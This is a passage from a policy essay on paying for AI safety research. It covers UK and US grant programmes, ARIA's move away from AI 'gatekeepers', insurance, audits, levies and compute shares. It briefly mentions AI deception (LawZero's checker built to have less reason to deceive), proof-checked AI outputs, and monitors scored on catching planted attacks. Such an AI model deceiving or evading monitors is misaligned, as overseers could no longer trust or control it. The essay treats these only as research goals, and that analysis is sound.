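The AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and donors to pay for outside research. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by the following February. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each.

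AISI picked out three of the winners to show the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as few goals of its own as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
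- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They are studying what an AI should remember, for example, because its owners can make it forget things, which an employer can't do to its staff.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. With today's optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible models will come out. The results of theirs should follow a known probability distribution.

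The first two have no obvious customers. The third might, because the Stanford team will also test whether a related change speeds up training, which would be a capability spillover.

The project does have a deep-tech side. At the launch, the UK government talked about "market incentives" as well as grants. Companies can apply, and the project offers them investment from private venture funders, so a start-up could get a grant for its research and then sell shares, much as a fusion company would. But the grants don't depend on expected sales. Reviewers judge a proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality and likely practical use, and on whether the team can deliver it.

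The AI Security Institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This protects taxpayers, but it suits universities better than independent researchers, who have to cover their own rent until they are paid.

It is unclear how much of the £27 million is public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and Australia's AI Safety Institute also contributed, but their amounts are unpublished. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so AI developers can have some influence on which outside research gets money.

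In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted projects that missed out in the first round would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. Some were presumably weak, but all had made the shortlist ahead of about 700 others.

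AISI's other grants are smaller. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A separate programme gave 20 teams up to £200,000 each to study the risks of using AI in systems such as financial markets and power grids.

### Why ARIA changed direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027.

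The programme's basic idea is to make AI prove that its work is safe. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a power grid:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification, such as a maximum acceptable chance of a blackout.
3. The AI produces the controller and a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof.

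A false proof fails the check, so nobody has to trust the AI, though people still have to trust the model and the specification. If the engineers forgot that storms bring down power lines, a system with a correct proof could still fail in a storm.

ARIA originally hoped to demonstrate this so convincingly that countries would agree to use powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper". Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes a plan to give £18 million to a single new organisation that would train AI systems for the job. ARIA dropped the plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical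 tools.

ARIA then cancelled a second round of grants for uses such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can download a powerful model and run it without one. Nora Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds there that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack.

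The first change makes economic sense, because companies were going to do the work anyway. The second may also be right, because AI-driven hacking is an urgent problem. But it moves public money from a way of restraining powerful AI, which few people would buy, to secure software, which many businesses want.

ARIA has still funded a lot of theory, for which venture capital has paid little or nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, York, Pisa and other universities, as well as independent mathematicians. Vanessa Kosoy led one completed project, on the learning theory of AI safety. The tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, so anyone can build on them.

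The applications are closer to deep tech, because ARIA lets teams keep some of their work private and sell it. One of those teams, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply chains and is developing products with industrial partners. If this works, companies will turn free public tools into commercial products, as drug companies do with NIH research. The tools could also have a large capability spillover. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning, and considers this a benefit.

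### AI Forge

The main American example is AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in June 2026. They plan a forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies to work on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack.

DARPA's case for the programme sounds much like the deep-tech argument. DARPA (2026) says private industry leaves some national security problems "underfunded and under-explored" because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". But that phrase covers both research that will have customers in ten years and research that will never have any. A government would have to keep funding the second kind.

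The government is the customer for some of this research. An army needs to know whether an AI will behave predictably in battle, so it has its own reason to pay for the research, as it does for radar. DARPA's *AI Forge* also lists faster adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies as an aim. Research for soldiers could still help everybody else, especially if the results are public and not just shared among the forum's members. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says universities should expect to share their intellectual property with the other members, preferably under open-source licences.

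AI Forge projects will each receive between $750,000 and $3 million, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). The launch included no total budget or list of recipients, according to *DARPA And NSF Quietly Stood Up A Joint Forum* (Almeida, 2026). Even 50 projects of the largest size would cost $150 million, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. An earlier NSF programme on safe machine learning was much smaller, at $10.9 million, and was run with Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called.

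### Next to the rest of the AI budget

Britain publishes enough figures for a rough comparison. These are its plans from before October 2026:

| What the money is for | Planned amount (£ million) |
|---|---|
| AISI, over four years | 240 |
| The AI Opportunities Action Plan, including AISI's £240 million | 2,000 |
| A unit to support British AI companies | Up to 500 |
| AI funding from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, over four years | 1,600 |

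Civil Service World's *Spending Review* is the source for the action plan and company unit, and the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* is the source for the research figure. Some of the amounts may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice.

AISI gets 12% of the action plan's money, or £1 for every £7 that goes to the rest of the plan. The big technology companies' capital spending is about 390 times the main safety funders' grants. The British government's AI budget is therefore far smaller, but a much larger share of it goes to safety. AISI gets only about 0.4% of the science department's total research money.

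The government added £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is twice the extra £60 million it gave a fund that invests in British AI companies. If AISI spent the new money over the same four years as its earlier funding, its budget would rise by half, to £90 million a year. The same package included £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for cyber defence. This spending could limit the damage from AI without making AI safer.

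### Why governments haven't paid for more

The people who benefit from safety research rarely ask for it. A new data centre brings jobs to a particular town and its owner can lobby for a subsidy, but patients don't write to their MP about a hospital hack that didn't happen. Ministers therefore tend to justify safety spending by its benefits to the economy. When the first Alignment Project grants were announced, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said, "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption".

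Visible accidents make it easier to argue for government spending on safety research. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the October increase to growing concern about AI safety after incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A year earlier, the government had planned to cut AISI's budget slightly. Waiting for accidents before increasing funding is a poor way to prepare for a catastrophe, because the first accident might be the worst.

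Sharing the benefits with other countries is a weaker excuse for not funding safety research, even for Britain, which has less than 1% of the world's people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion to Americans and about $690 million to Britons. The British figure is more than twice AISI's original four-year budget. A government that refuses to pay must think that the risk is tiny or that the research won't reduce it.

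Governments disagree about the risk. Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, describes the British government's AI policy as looser than the rest of Europe's, and reports that a letter from AI safety experts had alarmed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in late November. National security is easier to agree on, because a politician who thinks talk of extinction is silly can still want military AI that obeys orders. This may be why AI Forge relies on national security.

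A shortage of experts also limits how fast governments can spend money well. Each shortlisted applicant to the Alignment Project had about four weeks to work on the proposal with a specialist assigned by AISI, so a round ten times as large would need many more specialists. Donors and AI companies want the same people. Geoffrey Irving, for example, was AISI's chief scientist when the project began and now leads Resolution. Resolution's $160 million grant is worth almost exactly as much as AISI's £120 million increase.

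Hiring people with ties to AI companies also causes problems. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a job with Anthropic in 2026 and planned to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter asking the AI minister what safeguards were in place (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). But a government that refused to appoint anyone with such ties would have few experts to choose from.

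### Nobody seems to have measured the effects

AISI requires a final report on each Alignment Project grant and checks whether the researchers achieved what they had agreed to do. This helps identify grantees who did no work. But a project could meet all its goals without affecting any real AI system, or might have gone ahead without the grant. The Challenge Fund asks for research that "would not otherwise occur", but applicants have an obvious reason to promise that even if it isn't true.

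The science department estimates that £1 of public research money attracts £2 of private research money on average and produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. Those averages cover all kinds of research, but a proof about future AI will probably attract much less private money than a new battery, and its benefits could be enormous or zero.

Howell's method of comparing narrow winners with narrow losers would be hard to use here. The energy study had thousands of applicants and clear rankings, while the Alignment Project shortlisted 101 and let funders use different criteria. AISI could still follow the 41 it turned down and see how many did the research anyway. Papers would be easy to count, but it would be more useful to know whether the research led any developer to change how it trains or tests a model. Developers would have to disclose such a change, and it could take years to happen.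 The first grants were only announced in February 2026.

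## Which ways of paying fit research that has no paying buyer?

Safety research that nobody wants to buy needs either a new buyer or a funder who expects no income from it. Governments can create buyers by making developers pay for the risks they cause, through liability, compulsory insurance or required audits. Governments and donors can also pay for the research directly. The two approaches work best together, because making developers pay for risk gives them a reason to use safety methods, and direct funding supports research that would remain unprofitable for any developer.

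| Way of paying | Problem it addresses | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers don't pay for harm to outsiders | Developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers couldn't afford the damages | Developers and insurers |
| Required audits | Outsiders can't tell how careful a developer is | Auditors and whoever writes the rules |
| Grants | Others can use the results without paying | The funder |
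| Prizes and advance purchase commitments | The same, when the funder can't tell which proposal will work | Researchers, within the funder's target |
| Levies on chips or AI use | A lack of public money | Whoever spends the money |
| Required compute shares | Developers prefer to use their chips for other things | Developers |

### A charge on harm and a subsidy for research

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, 2012) explains why climate policy needs both a carbon tax and research subsidies. In its model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology. Improving dirty technology usually pays better because it has a head start and a bigger market.

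Suppose dirty energy sells for $100 billion a year and clean energy for $10 billion, and a discovery earns its inventor a tenth of the market's annual sales. A scientist can then earn $10 billion from dirty energy or $1 billion from clean energy. A carbon tax alone could draw the scientist to clean energy only if it moved most energy sales from dirty to clean, and it would have to be very high to do that while clean technology is still bad. A subsidy for clean energy research attracts scientists at a lower cost. It does little about pollution from existing power plants, but a moderate tax can deal with that.

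In the same way, a charge on AI harm would encourage developers to use the tests and monitors they already have, while a subsidy would pay for inventing better ones. The climate subsidy can be temporary if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, because companies will want to improve clean technology without help once it has caught up. But a proof about how to switch off a superhuman AI would have no customers, so its subsidy might have to be permanent.

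### Damages larger than the company

Liability, which makes a developer compensate its victims, is the simplest way to charge for harm. It works badly for catastrophes, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Research that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society but only $250 million to the developer.

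Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that suggest a developer was also risking a catastrophe. If our developer had a 50% chance of causing one such accident, extra damages of $20 billion would make it face the full $10 billion in expected costs before any disaster happened.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work. Courts have never used extra damages in this way, and American constitutional law might forbid it. A jury would also have to guess how closely a small accident was related to a disaster that never happened. Because verdicts would be so unpredictable, a developer might get more for its money from good lawyers than from safety research. Some catastrophes might also happen without a smaller accident first.

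### What insurers would pay for

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for risk in advance. If the insurer charges careful developers less, a developer can recover the cost of safety research through lower premiums.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout collects examples of insurers that reduced accidents by enforcing safety codes, inspecting customers and funding research. In other cases, insurers charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

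Insurers have the same free-rider problem as developers. Suppose a $20 million research project would save each of ten insurers $5 million in claims. None of them would pay for it alone, but if each contributed $2 million, each would come out $3 million ahead. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers set up a joint research body to study AI agents. Its models for this body include the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American car insurers and known for its crash tests. Insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Later, a project that pooled data on medical malpractice claims helped doctors find safer practices, and deaths fell sharply.

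AI insurers can learn much less from past claims. Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can finish is doubling about every four months, so last year's accidents are a poor guide to next year's. They suggest setting premiums based on performance tests, much as cyber insurers can use the results of a simulated attack. This would create new customers for evaluations and for research that makes them more accurate.

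But three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could lead thousands of customers to make claims at the same time. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now. This protects the insurers but removes their reason to fund research that would prevent a widespread failure. For the worst disasters, the same report discusses a separate insurer for frontier developers, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, and government support.

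Trout favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A single insurer would get all the savings from its research because it would have no competitors to share them with. The developers who owned it might prefer low premiums to expensive research, but each would also be paying for the others' accidents, so would want them to be careful. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would only be promising to pay itself.

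Trout and several co-authors work in insurance, so they may gain if governments take this advice. Their examples from other industries are still useful, but none involves an accident that could kill everyone.

### A fee for training powerful AI

In the 2024 proposal, the government would insure developers against disasters that private insurers can't cover. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on a careful estimate of its risk. If experts thought a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the fee might be $100 million. A developer could save $50 million by proving that it had halved the risk.

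The American government has charged nuclear power plants for a similar guarantee. But it based the fee on each plant's maximum power, so operators couldn't lower the fee by running their plants more safely.

The difficult part is estimating the risk. Trout suggests regularly surveying independent experts, insurers and developers, using a bonus system called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give an answer and predict how others will answer. If 30% choose "1 in 1,000" but the average prediction was 15%, everyone who chose it gets a bonus. This rewards honesty because people tend to think their real opinion is more common than others expect.

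Developers would still want low fees, so Trout would leave out a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee, and make sure that most respondents had no financial interest in the result. The survey might also help security, since a developer could reveal how dangerous it thought its technology was without explaining how it worked.

However, honest answers can still be wrong, and a small error in the estimated risk could greatly change the fee. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing every American would mean a fee of $340 billion, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in their 2026 share sales. A 1 in 10 million chance would mean a fee of $340 million, which either company could pay. The survey results would in effect determine whether anyone could train the model. If they depend that heavily on guesses, governments would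 probably be better off setting a lower fee and using direct safety rules for the worst risks.

### Matching what developers give

Trout would use some of the fees to fund safety research through quadratic matching, a method that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed for public goods. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money according to this formula, where each *c* is one developer's contribution:

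total funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million. The formula favours projects that many developers find useful, because free-riding hurts those projects most.

It would help the five developers in the hospital example, none of whom would spend $10 million alone to prevent break-ins that cost each of them $4 million. With matching, they could give $400,000 each:

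(5 × √0.4)² = $10 million

Together they would pay $2 million, and the government would pay $8 million. If one developer refused to contribute, total funding would fall from $10 million to $6.4 million, which wouldn't be enough for the project. That developer would save $400,000 but lose the chance to avoid $4 million in damage.

The mathematics also works when a project can be any size. One more dollar from a developer raises the total by the sum of all the square roots, *S*, divided by the square root of its own contribution. A developer stops giving when that increase is worth exactly one dollar to it. If an extra dollar of research is worth *v* to that developer, this happens when:

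*v* = √*c* / *S*

The right sides for all the developers add up to 1, so the project stops growing when another dollar of research would bring them one dollar of benefit in total. That is the best size for them as a group. Benefits to everyone else count only if liability or fees make developers care about them.

The method's obvious weakness is that developers could cheat. A developer that split $2 million equally among five fake contributors would get $10 million for its project. Developers could also agree to support each other's projects. Trout recognises both dangers and says the method needs more testing.

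Trout expects projects to need little checking because the risk fees would already encourage developers to choose useful ones. That seems optimistic, since developers would also like projects that improved their products, and the government could match money they would have spent anyway. Independent reviewers would have to exclude ordinary product research before the government matched any spending.

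### The first required audits

Governments can also create a buyer by requiring developers to pay for outside checks. The White House accord is an early attempt. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies that signed it have agreed to these dates:

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team that monitors model safety |
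| 31 December 2026 | To hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028.

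Suppose the six companies each pay $10 million a year for audits, an invented figure. The $60 million total would roughly equal what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give for AI safety in 2026. But much of it would pay for people to apply existing tests. Auditors will fund research into better tests only if it helps them win customers, and a company that must buy an audit may prefer one that is cheap and easy to pass. According to the subtitle of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly.

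Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who can be an auditor or what counts as a conflict of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then be paid to approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of its report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from rules that keep out less qualified competitors, but the problem is real. A regulator might solve it by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

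The companies' influence over the rules is another concern. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". OpenAI also supports some compulsory rules. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, it recommends the Illinois law, along with laws in California and New York, as a model for Congress. The Illinois law may be sensible and practical, or OpenAI may expect it to be easy to satisfy. The first compulsory audits should help show which, if the auditors can publish bad results.

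### Paying for results

Grants are the best way to pay for most theory, because researchers need a salary while they work and may discover something useful that nobody asked for. The funder takes the risk that the project will fail.

A prize moves that risk to the researchers. A team with a 20% chance of winning $10 million can sensibly spend up to $2 million trying, but it has to find the $2 million first. Prizes therefore suit a company with savings better than a theorist who needs a salary. The funder benefits because it doesn't have to know in advance who will succeed or how.

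Prizes work best with a target that judges can measure. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Judges have no comparable way to measure whether a superhuman AI is safe. A funder could offer a prize for a monitor that catches 99% of planted attacks, but researchers might design it for the attacks they expect in the test. Secret tests would help, though they wouldn't show whether the monitor could catch a much more capable AI. Judges can also reward good finished work without a fixed target, but researchers then have to guess what the judges will like.

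An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. They could describe the vaccine they wanted and count the doses.

For AI safety, a donor might promise to pay $20 million for a new monitor once three leading developers had used it for a year. This would reward researchers for making something that developers are willing to use, which a good test score doesn't guarantee. But it would also give developers a lot of power over who got paid. The researchers would also need to trust the donor, who might be tempted to offer less once the researchers had spent their own money. Putting the $20 million in a separate account at the start would solve this last problem.

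Prizes and purchase commitments are therefore most useful for specific tools, such as monitors and tests, and much less useful for theory, where the hardest part may be working out what the target should be.

### A levy on chips or AI use

A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, could fund public grants and prizes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, describe a tax that would add a percentage to the price of using a model. At a rate of 10%, a developer that charged a customer $1 would pay the government 10 cents. Cloud companies would count the tokens, because developers could otherwise report too few.

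Irwin and colleagues propose taxes to protect government revenue if AI replaces workers, not to fund safety research, but a government could use the money for either. They would tax only final customers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They discuss the objection that such taxes would slow innovation, and admit that people who run models on their own computers would be hard to tax.

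A token tax is a poor way to charge developers for the danger they create, because careful and reckless developers would pay the same rate. A developer would also owe nothing on an unreleased model, however dangerous, because it has no customers.

A levy on AI chips would cover unreleased models too. If, as a guess, half of the four biggest technology companies' $720 billion of capital spending in 2026 went on AI chips, a 1% levy would raise $3.6 billion. That is almost twice what the 13 main safety funders expect to give. Such a small levy would hardly change how anyone used their chips. It would also not ease the shortage of people who can judge safety proposals, and a government might spend the money on something else, such as roads.

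### Whose computing should go to safety?

Instead of imposing the tax, a government could require developers to use some of their own computing for safety. Gan reports that Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks where the extra computing should come from.

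The model has one developer, which at first uses 45% of its computing for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. As in Gan's model of three racing companies, it takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human experts. Extra computing for safety can come from either of the other two uses:

- If customers give it up, they get less service during those months, but the new models arrive on time.
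- If capability research gives it up, safety researchers have more time before each new model arrives. Customers keep their service but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the chips that become free when capability research ends.

The better source is the one that removes more danger for each unit of service that customers lose. This depends on how much customers will gain when capability research ends. Gan assumes that the value of computing to customers rises with its square root, so four times as much computing is worth twice as much. In the main example, capability research is the cheaper source if:

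√(customers' later share / customers' present share) − 1 < 34%

Customers' present share is 35.2%, after some of their computing has gone to safety. If customers can use all the freed chips, their share will later rise to 95%, and the left side is 64%. Delay then causes a large loss, so the extra safety computing should come from customers. If they can't use those chips, their share only returns to 45%, and the left side is 13%. In that case, capability research should give up computing too.

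The answer also depends on how much computing goes to research now. In the model, if capability research starts with more than 64% of all computing, the computing for extra safety work should come from that share, whatever happens later. Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers, so Gan thinks it should take the computing for extra safety work from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research may be below 64%.

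Safety research also reduces risk more when more of it is done early. Suppose customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the developer uses the freed computing to keep the safety share at 14.8% throughout, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts with more than a third of its computing on safety and reduces the share later, the risk falls to 51%. Early research helps prevent every later danger, and customers lose less because the developer has fewer chips and worse models at the start.

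These results depend on assumed risks. The 75% initial risk comes from the same scenario as in the racing model, and Gan chose the effectiveness of safety research to match a guess that a one-year pause would reduce the risk to 40%. If the initial risk is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. We can use the model to compare ways of sharing computing, but not to estimate how much safer the world would be. Anyone who believed the numbers would find a 51% chance of catastrophe too high and would probably want to slow AI down much more. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond.

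Developers could get around a required share of computing for safety by relabelling capability research as safety research, and auditors would have trouble catching them. Anthropic, for example, normally plans its computing as one pool and relied on rough labels for its 6% estimate. The accord doesn't require any computing for safety, so its auditors won't necessarily check how developers label their research.

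Even honest labels wouldn't solve the problem when research improves both safety and capability. An auditor would have to decide how to count such work, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gan compares fixed shares, chosen before anyone knows how safety research works, with the best shares a regulator could choose if it knew. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher under the fixed shares than under the best ones if safety work doesn't improve capability, but up to 5.9 points higher if it does.
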